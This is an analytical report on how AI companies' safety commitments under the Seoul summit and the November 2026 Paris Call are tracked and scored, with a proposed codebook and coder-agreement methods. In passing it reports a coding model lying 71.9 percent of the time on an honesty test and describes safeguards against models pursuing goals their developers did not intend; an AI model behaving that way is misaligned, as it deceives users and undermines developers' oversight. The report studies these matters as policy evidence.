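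SaferAI's scores measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work, although people often describe them as ratings of quality. One researcher scored each criterion first and two others reviewed the scores, so there is no independent second set to compare. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24 percent. The study discloses this and gives a reason for every score, so readers can check G42's result. A few academics have proposed other rubrics, including one with seven criteria graded from A to F, without applying them to the frameworks.

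The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers far more than the Seoul promise. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The index has 37 indicators in six domains, from safety frameworks to whistleblowing and military use. Only four concern the content of the frameworks, and one records whether the company signed at Seoul and published a framework. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the experts agreed.

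Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quoted its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff". Two of the indicators reflect the institute's own interests: whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now, and whether it answered the institute's survey.

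### The same companies under each tracker

The table compares four of the original signatories.

| Company | METR: framework published | The Midas Project: promise fulfilled, February 2025 | Stelling and colleagues: framework score | Future of Life Institute: frameworks, 2026 | Future of Life Institute: overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Top grade, B− | 34% | B− | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | Not every component | 21% | C− | D+ |
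| xAI | Yes | Not every component | 16% | D | F |
| Mistral | No | Not every component | Not scored | F | F |

The order is the same in every column, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its frameworks domain, so those two columns are not independent. The assessments also date from different times. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, while the experts saw the revised 2026 policy. The institute says SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

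xAI's results depend most on the rules. It had only a draft when Midas graded it, and the draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's research. xAI published a fuller version in August 2025, six months late, and METR's list doesn't distinguish it from frameworks that came out on time. Stelling and colleagues gave that version 22 percent for identifying risks, the same as Google DeepMind's, but 5 percent for dealing with them. The experts failed xAI overall partly because of its conduct, including reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

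Two of the trackers rank Google DeepMind and Meta in opposite order. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, at 21 percent to Google's 20, because its framework has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring after release, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute's experts put Google well ahead, at 2.01 points to Meta's 1.32 on a scale where an A is worth 4. They also considered factors such as published research and outside testing, on which Google has a longer record. A company could rise in the first ranking by rewriting its framework, but would need to do more to rise in the second.

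The experts gave companies little credit for publication alone. xAI got a D for its framework, but Z.ai and Alibaba got a D− without having published one, and Alibaba had not signed at Seoul. The experts gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. By METR's list, xAI kept the promise and Z.ai broke it.

The institute's letter grades also depend on how it rounds. It gave OpenAI a C for an average of 2.28 because a C+ starts at 2.3. If it rounded each average to the nearest grade, OpenAI would get a C+, and only Mistral would fail instead of three companies. Anthropic would get a B−, which would contradict the title of eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

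### Published frameworks with unclear thresholds

If publishing a framework is enough to pass, a company can keep its promise without saying clearly what would make it stop. The Future of Life Institute compared the thresholds of the five companies in its index that have published one.

| Company | Harm it aims to prevent | How it defines the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage | Mostly descriptions of what a model can do |
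| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Mostly descriptions, with no clear link to particular tests |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a detailed definition | Descriptions throughout |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk | Test scores for hacking, but none disclosed for chemical and biological risks |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | Test scores for some risks, without matching safeguards |

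All five companies discuss thresholds, so a scorer who only looked for the word "threshold" would pass them all. If the scorer applied the Seoul sentence about assessing whether thresholds have been breached, Google DeepMind would probably fail, and so would Meta on chemical and biological risks. None of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored above 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept.

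The companies have a reasonable defence. The Seoul text refers to the "evolving state of the science", and Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised its emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops. Nobody has a settled method for turning a test score into a probability of mass casualties, and a precise number without good evidence could give false confidence. Cohere left out some risks altogether, including that of models copying themselves, arguing similarly that the studies of those risks were immature.

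Unclear wording has already caused disputes about model releases. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. A tracker that recorded only whether OpenAI had a framework could not have settled the question, and no independent body had the authority to settle it before the release.

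Google had a similar dispute that month over an upgrade to its Deep Think mode. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google first said its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro covered the upgrade, then said it had done further safety evaluations.

In its August 2025 framework, xAI ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. As with the G7's minerals roadmap, the precise threshold made the apparent failure visible, so a tracker needs to score the clarity of a threshold separately from the company's conduct.

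A company can also remove a threshold before finalizing its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds that the company dropped from the final version. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's limits. The draft was not a commitment, but someone who read only the final framework would not know that these limits had existed.

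### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published an early version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Its central promise was to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards available. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company replaced its binding unilateral commitments with industry-wide recommendations that it does not commit to following on its own. CNN's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) described the new policy as a nonbinding framework that Anthropic says can and will change.

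One reason Anthropic gave publicly was that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted by Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. Gallagher reports another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But if the pressure was as strong as he says, a strict threshold can make a company's own test results less trustworthy.

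Critics saw a broader retreat. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a robust commitment against releasing models that it considers highly dangerous. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, was advising xAI, a competitor of all three, when the companies signed at Seoul. The Future of Life Institute's experts agreed in substance and found that Meta had also weakened its pause pledge. One said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

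The trackers handle such a change very differently:

- METR lists the version of each policy, so a weaker version changes the version number but not the count.
- Midas gave its Seoul grades in February 2025, a year before the revision. It records later changes and suspected violations on a separate dashboard called Watchtower.
- SaferAI keeps its criteria fixed, so its score should fall when a company weakens its wording.
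- The Future of Life Institute lets its experts decide how much a retreat matters. Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ both before and after the revision.

The Seoul indicator in the institute's index lists Anthropic's framework as published and "substantially implemented", based on the company's answer to the survey. In the index's frameworks domain, however, the experts criticise the company for abandoning the pledge. Both assessments can be right, because a company can fully carry out a policy it has just weakened.

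Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise depends on which part a scorer uses. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they published their reasons, and Anthropic did so. But they also promised to set out processes under which they would further develop and deploy a model only if they judged that its remaining risks would stay below the thresholds. Anthropic's policy of considering a pause partly in light of what its competitors do doesn't seem to meet that condition. The fairest record would show that Anthropic met this part in February 2025 and has probably not met it since February 2026. To show both, a tracker would need to rescore companies and keep their old scores.

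It would also help to distinguish a promise that has been weakened from one that has been revised on better evidence. For example, a company may raise a threshold because new tests show that the old one was too cautious. Outsiders have trouble telling the two apart, so Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes with a justification for each.

### Did Seoul cause the frameworks?

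Some of the companies already had the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. In its press release, the British government asked for frameworks only from companies that "have not done so already", and OpenAI said in the same release that it had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before. A post from May 2024, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had such documents, and that few people checked whether the companies followed them.

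The other thirteen of the original sixteen companies had no framework in May 2024. In February 2025, Midas judged that ten of the sixteen had fully or partly met the commitments, so up to seven companies appear to have produced their first framework within nine months, counting xAI's draft. As a rough measure of change, that is 54 percent of the thirteen, or 46 percent without xAI.

Many companies published frameworks in the period the Seoul text set, which is fairly good evidence that the promise had an effect. Some might have done so anyway, since their competitors had frameworks and the EU had already adopted its AI Act. The companies that missed the deadline seem to have felt little pressure afterwards. None of the six original signatories without a framework appears on METR's list, and Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026.

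Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign is less encouraging. Among Chinese companies, signing made no visible difference. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign or publish a framework, while Z.ai, 01.AI and MiniMax signed but had not published one when SaferAI did its study. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a company's home country may matter more than its signature.

Since 2025, new laws have made it much harder to tell whether a company that publishes or updates a safety framework is acting on the Seoul commitments or complying with the law. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's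 AI Office.

xAI's framework is an early example of the difficulty. It came out in August 2025, the month in which the EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the code. The document could be a late response to Seoul, preparation for European rules, or both. Anthropic's definition of severe harm is easier to trace. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion match those in SB 53, and they appear in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published just before the law took effect.

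That second document may also show a drawback of making frameworks enforceable. Gallagher argues that Anthropic kept its detailed promises in a voluntary policy and wrote a less detailed one for the regulator, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Companies that face fines for breaking their own rules have a reason to write rules that are hard to break. However, one case does not establish a pattern. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has also argued that the law's lack of detailed requirements is a strength while the technology is changing quickly.

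A scorer could also miss the difference between legal duties and the Seoul promise to publish a framework. Mistral signed the EU code, so it may have given the AI Office a framework that the public has never seen. That could satisfy the code, but it would not keep the Seoul promise.

Seoul may have influenced the laws themselves. According to Gallagher, legislators built SB 53 and New York's law around the frameworks that companies were already writing, much as Hendrycks had predicted on signing day. If the summit helped make such frameworks normal, part of its effect is in the legislation, where none of the four trackers would count it. But the practice began in 2023, and legislators could have copied it from Anthropic or OpenAI without a summit. To measure Seoul's effect on companies, a scorer should rely mainly on what they published between May 2024 and February 2025, before SB 53 existed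 and the EU's obligations applied.

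## The Paris Call of November 2026: writing the scoring rules before the evidence arrives

Governments and AI companies agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. It is a good subject for a codebook because almost no evidence exists yet of whether anyone has kept it, so a scorer who fixes the rules now cannot know which signatories those rules will favour. The researchers who scored the White House promises wrote some of their rules after seeing the evidence.

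### Two official lists of signatories

Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. Government.nl's list, published a day later, has nine states and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the company Sakana AI and the civil society groups.

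Both governments date all the signatures to 9 November. The Canadian page describes the Call as open to new endorsements and still being updated, which probably explains the three extra states but not the missing company. The later list is the better basis for scoring, but Sakana AI should be marked "unconfirmed" until the company or the French government clarifies whether it is a signatory. The nine companies on the later list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

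SaferAI, one of the civil society groups that endorsed the Paris Call, rates companies' safety frameworks. If it also scored the Paris Call, it would need to disclose its endorsement.

Not every participant signed. Macron wrote afterwards that there were about fifty participants and that everyone had made commitments on three priorities. But Stanciuc reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part, and the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

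### What the signatories promised

The promises fall under three headings. Under the first, policymakers, researchers and developers agree to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository.

The second heading covers responsibility. All signatories commit to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support independent evaluation, and to build mechanisms for shutting down their models. Under the third heading, the signatories commit to share information, report incidents and build early warning systems, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

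The promise of strict compliance, which sounds the firmest, depends on what national authorities have done. It places a real obligation on a company only in countries with detailed rules, where the law already imposes that obligation.

The signatories set no deadline, no common limit on risk and no penalty. They named nobody to check compliance and did not promise to report on their progress. In *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Josh Scott (2026) points out that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how well the commitments can work without the United States and China.

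News summaries can make the promises sound stronger than they are. Josh Scott wrote that the companies committed to shutting down their systems "when things go awry". In the official text, they promise only to have the means to do so, with no rule for when they must use them. A coder working from Scott's article could fail a company for leaving a faulty model running, even though the company had kept its promise.

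The official versions also differ by one word. In the version on the French presidency's website, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian page omits "verification". The word appears in a description of the day's discussions, so its absence does not change the list of commitments. A codebook should still name the version it uses and include a copy, because other differences between versions could matter more.

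### CeSIA's objection

CeSIA, the French group that judged the Call to lack means of enforcement, had already argued in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* against relying on voluntary principles, which it expected to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored. It called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. Such an agency could set common red lines and verify that developers respect them.

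The Call provides for oversight by national authorities and for independent evaluation, which is more than the signatories offered at Bletchley. However, it gives those authorities no new powers, and developers keep considerable control over when outsiders evaluate their models.

CeSIA's objection is partly a prediction, and a scorer can test that part. CeSIA was probably right if companies in 2027 keep only the promises that some law also requires, and too pessimistic about voluntary principles if they also keep the ones they had no legal duty to keep.

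### Eleven commitments and many sentences that promise nothing

The table splits the official text into eleven commitments. An outsider could clearly establish whether a signatory had kept six of them as written.

| Commitment | Who made it | Operative verb | Testable as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluation and risk management | All | "establishing" | Yes |
| Technical cooperation | All | "reinforcing" | No |
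| Non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format | All | "publish" | Yes |
| A shared public repository | All | "creating" | Yes |
| Strict compliance with safety standards | All | "ensure" | No |
| Model capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "disclose" | Yes |
| Evaluation by independent evaluators | Developers | "support" | No |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "implement" | Yes |
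| A clear governance structure | Developers | "working on" | No |
| Information sharing, reporting and early warning | All | "committed to" | No |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "offer" | Yes |

Another coder could reach a different total. Splitting information sharing, reporting and early warning into separate commitments would give 13, while treating the repository as part of the commitment to publish would give 10. Some of the "yes" entries are also debatable. A shutdown mechanism either exists or doesn't, but outsiders cannot see it, and only the developer knows which risks are "known".

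The table leaves out the general promise to create a "structured framework for cooperation" because the three headings already cover its content, and counting it separately would credit the same work twice. It also leaves out sentences about what standards "would" do or what a repository "could" contain.

The signatories merely "recognize" something in four places, and the G7 Research Group never counts recognising the importance of something as a commitment. These sentences contain some of the most specific ideas in the Call:

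- laws that clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage
- real-time monitoring of new model capabilities, rigorous internal red-teaming and protection for companies' own researchers
- a common way of classifying incidents, and prompt warnings about serious ones

The signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing warnings, but they could leave this possible new mechanism unexplored without breaking a promise. Developers similarly "acknowledge" the danger of people removing safeguards from models, but do not promise to prevent it.

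### The testability rule in research on election pledges

Political scientists who study election pledges have long had to decide which promises they can score. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed, Naurin et al., 2017) counts a statement as a pledge only if it commits a party to a specific action or outcome and researchers can clearly determine whether that action or outcome occurred. "We will hire 5,000 nurses" would count as a pledge, but "we will stand by our nurses" would not.

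Parties keep more of their testable promises than their reputation suggests. François Pétry and Benoît Collette reviewed earlier studies in *Measuring How Political Parties Keep Their Promises* (2009) and found that parties fulfilled 67 percent of their promises on average. Thomson and colleagues applied common definitions to more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that governed alone kept the highest share of their pledges. In coalitions, a party was more likely to keep a pledge if it held the top government post or if another governing party had made a similar pledge.

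If the same pattern holds for the Paris Call, signatories will do better on promises they can keep alone. A government can set up a whistleblower channel without asking anyone abroad, but a common framework needs agreement among governments and companies with different interests. The comparison has limits, because a governing party usually controls a budget and a legislative programme and can be removed by voters, whereas no one can vote a company out of the Paris Call.

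The testability rule makes scores more reliable, but it excludes five of the eleven commitments, including independent evaluation, compliance with safety standards and early warning. These probably matter more for safety than a repository does. If the signatories keep four of the six testable commitments, their fulfilment rate would be 67 percent, although the scorer would have confirmed only 36 percent of all eleven.

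The rule also rewards vague drafting. A negotiator who changes "publish" to "work towards publishing" removes a possible failure from the count. If this happens often, compliance rates could rise from one summit to the next while the signatories promise less.

A scorer can limit this problem by always publishing the number of untestable commitments next to the fulfilment rate. The scorer can also set a threshold for an important vague promise and report that promise's result separately, because the threshold is partly the scorer's own invention.

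### A codebook for five commitments

The codebook below is a worked example and does not belong to any existing tracker. It covers four of the testable commitments and adds independent evaluation because it is too important to leave out. The first table lists the thresholds.

| Commitment | Who is scored | Full compliance | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish evaluation findings | Each signatory that evaluates frontier models | Publishes findings for every model it evaluates and that is on the market, in a format other signatories also use | Publishes for some models only, or in its own format |
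| Support independent evaluation | Each frontier developer | Outside evaluators test every new frontier model before release | They test only some models, or test them only after release |
| Implement shutdown mechanisms | Each frontier developer | An outsider confirms a working mechanism for public use, internal use and training | The mechanism covers only some of these, or only the company vouches for it |
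| Offer whistleblower channels | Each government | AI workers can report systemic risks confidentially, with legal protection from retaliation | A channel exists, but its scope or legal protection is incomplete |
| Establish a common framework | All signatories, with one joint score | Most governments and most companies adopt a published framework for evaluation and risk management | They publish a draft, or cover only one of the two subjects |

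The second table sets the rules for evidence and the baseline, which the scorer should record as of 9 November 2026.

| Commitment | Accepted evidence | If there is no evidence | Baseline to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish evaluation findings | The published findings | Failure | Each signatory's most recent published findings and their format |
| Support independent evaluation | A statement from the evaluator; the company's word alone earns at most partial compliance | Failure, unless the company has published a valid exception | Outside evaluations in the year before signing |
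| Implement shutdown mechanisms | An audit summary or a technical description without sensitive details | "Unknown", left out of the rate but reported next to it | Each company's written account of what it could already shut down |
| Offer whistleblower channels | A law, an official guide or a working reporting page | Failure, after a search and two attempts to reach officials | Laws and channels already in force |
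| Establish a common framework | A joint publication and statements of adoption | Failure | Existing codes, company frameworks and guidance from the institutes' network |

The assessment date for all five is 9 November 2027. Without a date, no promise in the Call can fail, though signatories could rightly object that they never agreed to a one-year limit. A year gives a government time to open a reporting channel, but it may be too short for 18 signatories to agree on a framework. The scorer should therefore assess the framework again in November 2028 and keep both results. A signatory that joins later gets a year from the day it signs.

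The scorer treats missing evidence differently depending on the promise. A signatory that promised to publish something and published nothing has broken its promise. But a company that says nothing about its shutdown mechanism may still have a good one, so the scorer records its compliance as unknown. Suppose six developers are in scope, three provide good evidence of full compliance, and three do not reply. The scorer would report three as fully compliant and three as unknown, so the true rate of full compliance is between 50 and 100 percent.

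The scorer also needs a rule for who counts as a "developer of frontier models", because the signatories did not define the term. Hugging Face is best known for hosting other people's models, Synthesia makes AI-generated videos and Black Forest Labs makes image generators. Each company should state publicly whether it considers itself in scope. A company that says no would get "not applicable" for the developer commitments rather than full marks, which some companies received in the White House study for promises that did not apply to them. If the company later advertises a frontier model, the scorer can bring it into scope.

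Baselines matter most for the whistleblower promise. Since 2019, EU law has required member states to provide confidential channels for people who report certain breaches of EU law, so Finland, France and the Netherlands already had this duty before the Call. Britain has had a law protecting whistleblowers since 1998. But the Call covers concerns about "systemic risks", and an employee could have good reason to fear a model that breaks no law. The scorer would have to check whether each country's law protects that employee. A government whose law already did so before the Call has complied fully without changing anything, so the scorer should record compliance and change separately, as the Open Government Partnership does.

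### Who decides what is appropriate

The promise on independent evaluation is the most heavily qualified in the Call. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Neither qualification applies to the promise to disclose capabilities and risks, which comes earlier in the same sentence.

The signatories did not say who decides whether an evaluation is appropriate, so in practice each developer decides for itself. A scorer has no authority to take over that decision, and often lacks the confidential information needed to make it well. The scorer can, however, require the developer to make its decision in public. To claim an exception under this codebook, a company must publish a notice by the day it releases the model, stating:

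- which model and which kind of evaluation the exception covers
- why the evaluation would be inappropriate or out of proportion to the risk
- who in the company made the decision
- what new evidence would change it

The coder checks that the notice is complete and does not contradict the company's own risk assessment. For example, a company that rates a model as high-risk for hacking cannot claim that an outside test of the model's hacking abilities would be disproportionate. The coder does not otherwise judge whether the company's reason is good.

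How exceptions are counted can change the score considerably. Suppose a company releases four models. Outsiders evaluate two, the company publishes a valid exception for the third, and says nothing about the fourth. Leaving the exception out gives a compliance rate of two in three, or 67 percent. Counting it as compliance gives 75 percent, and counting it as failure gives 50 percent. Leaving it out best fits the wording, because the company promised nothing for cases where evaluation is inappropriate. But a company could then exempt every model and never fail, so the number of exceptions must appear next to the rate.

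The codebook should identify the notice as the scorer's own rule, since companies could fairly object that they never promised to publish their reasons. Without the notice, though, the scorer could not distinguish a developer that carefully decided against an evaluation from one that never considered it. A company that disagrees can give its reasons late, and the scorer can publish a second result that accepts them.

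The words "consistent with existing practices" could excuse a company that changes nothing, or they could concern only how evaluations happen, for instance under existing contracts and confidentiality rules. The codebook uses the second, narrower reading because the first would leave almost nothing to score, though a lawyer for one of the companies might well prefer the first.

Other qualifying phrases are easier to handle. Developers promise to shut down only operations "within their control", which is reasonable because a company cannot switch off a model that others have downloaded and run on their own computers. The publisher decides which findings are "non-sensitive", but it should list the kinds it withheld. Readers could then tell a two-page summary that omits all the hacking tests from one that omits only the instructions for an attack.

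### Coder agreement and Cohen's kappa

Even a detailed codebook leaves room for judgment, so two people should score every item without seeing each other's answers. The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of items on which their scores match. That percentage can be misleading when most signatories pass, because two careless coders who mark nearly everything as fulfilled will agree most of the time.

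The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two coders score the same 100 items. Each coder marks 80 items as fulfilled, and their scores match on 80 items.

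| | Second coder: fulfilled | Second coder: not fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: fulfilled** | 70 | 10 |
| **First coder: not fulfilled** | 10 | 10 |

If they had scored at random at these rates, both would have marked an item as fulfilled 64 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.80) and as not fulfilled 4 percent of the time (0.20 × 0.20). Chance agreement is therefore 68 percent, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.375.

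The table shows that the coders agreed on 80 percent of the items, but the second coder agreed with only half of the 20 failures the first one found. The scores are therefore least reliable for identifying signatories that broke their promises. If each coder had marked half of the items as fulfilled, the same 80 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

On a common scale from Richard Landis and Gary Koch (1977), 0.375 is "fair" and anything above 0.60 is "substantial", though they admitted their cut-offs were arbitrary. The White House study's 75.6 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.51, assuming both coders gave points at the final rate of 53 percent.

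When almost every item passes, a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero. If two coders each pass 95 percent of items and agree on 92 percent, kappa is only about 0.16. If both coders had given all twenty G20 members full marks for the New Delhi promise on AI, kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. A scorer should therefore publish the full table of agreements and disagreements along with kappa.

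The basic version of kappa also gives a disagreement between full and partial compliance the same weight as one between full compliance and failure. Cohen later introduced a weighted kappa that penalises larger disagreements more, which suits a codebook with three levels.

The sample is also small. The five commitments produce at most 46 scores: 18 for publishing findings, 9 each for independent evaluation, shutdown mechanisms and whistleblower channels, and 1 for the framework. With 46 scores, a kappa of 0.375 has a margin of error from about 0.01 to 0.74, so the coders' agreement could be anywhere from almost random to quite good. The coders would learn more by first practising on an older text, such as the Seoul commitments, and rewriting any rule they applied differently. They should then freeze the codebook before scoring the Paris Call.

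Coders can also disagree about what counts as a commitment. Two coders might agree on every score for the eleven commitments while a third finds thirteen. A scorer should therefore measure agreement on the list of commitments separately from agreement on whether signatories kept them.

### Language models as coders

Language models can read far more documents than a small team can, and researchers already use them to code political texts. How reliable the models are depends heavily on the task and the setup. In *Codebook LLMs* (2025), Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith tested several small open models with real codebooks for protests, political violence and party manifestos, and compared the results with human labels. The models had trouble following the codebooks without further training, but training them on examples substantially improved their accuracy.

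This matters for the Paris Call because the codebook gives ordinary words special meanings. A model may apply the usual meaning of "support" instead of the rule that a company's own claims count as partial compliance at most.

Joachim Baumann, Paul Röttger, Aleksandra Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, examined how labelling errors affect a study's conclusions. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Compared with conclusions based on human labels, about one in three was wrong with the best models and about half were wrong with small models. A researcher could also get a preferred result by trying different models and prompts.

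Current models are much better than those in either study, so their error rates are probably lower. But the researcher can still choose among prompts, so the scorer should fix the model version and the prompt in the codebook before the evidence arrives, and publish both. Running the same model twice is a poor substitute for a second coder, since both runs are likely to make the same mistakes.

Scoring the Paris Call by machine also creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere all signed it, and all make language models. If a scorer used one of those models, a signatory's product would be scoring that signatory and its competitors. Removing company names from the evidence would help, but a model could often still recognise a company from its product names or the style of its reports.

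With only 46 scores to give, people can do the scoring themselves. Models would be more useful for finding evidence, since nine governments and nine companies will publish material in several languages over the year. *PledgeTracker* (2025), by Yulong Chen, Michael Schlichtkrull, Zhenyun Deng and colleagues, describes a system that searches for evidence about a political pledge and arranges it in a timeline. When professional fact-checkers tried the system in their own work, it reduced the effort of checking a pledge.

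A timeline would suit the Paris Call because it shows whether an action came before or after 9 November 2026. The coders would still have to read each source and decide whether it meets the threshold. They should also search by hand for documents from a sample of signatories, because a system that misses a document in Norwegian or Japanese could lead them to score a kept promise as a failure.
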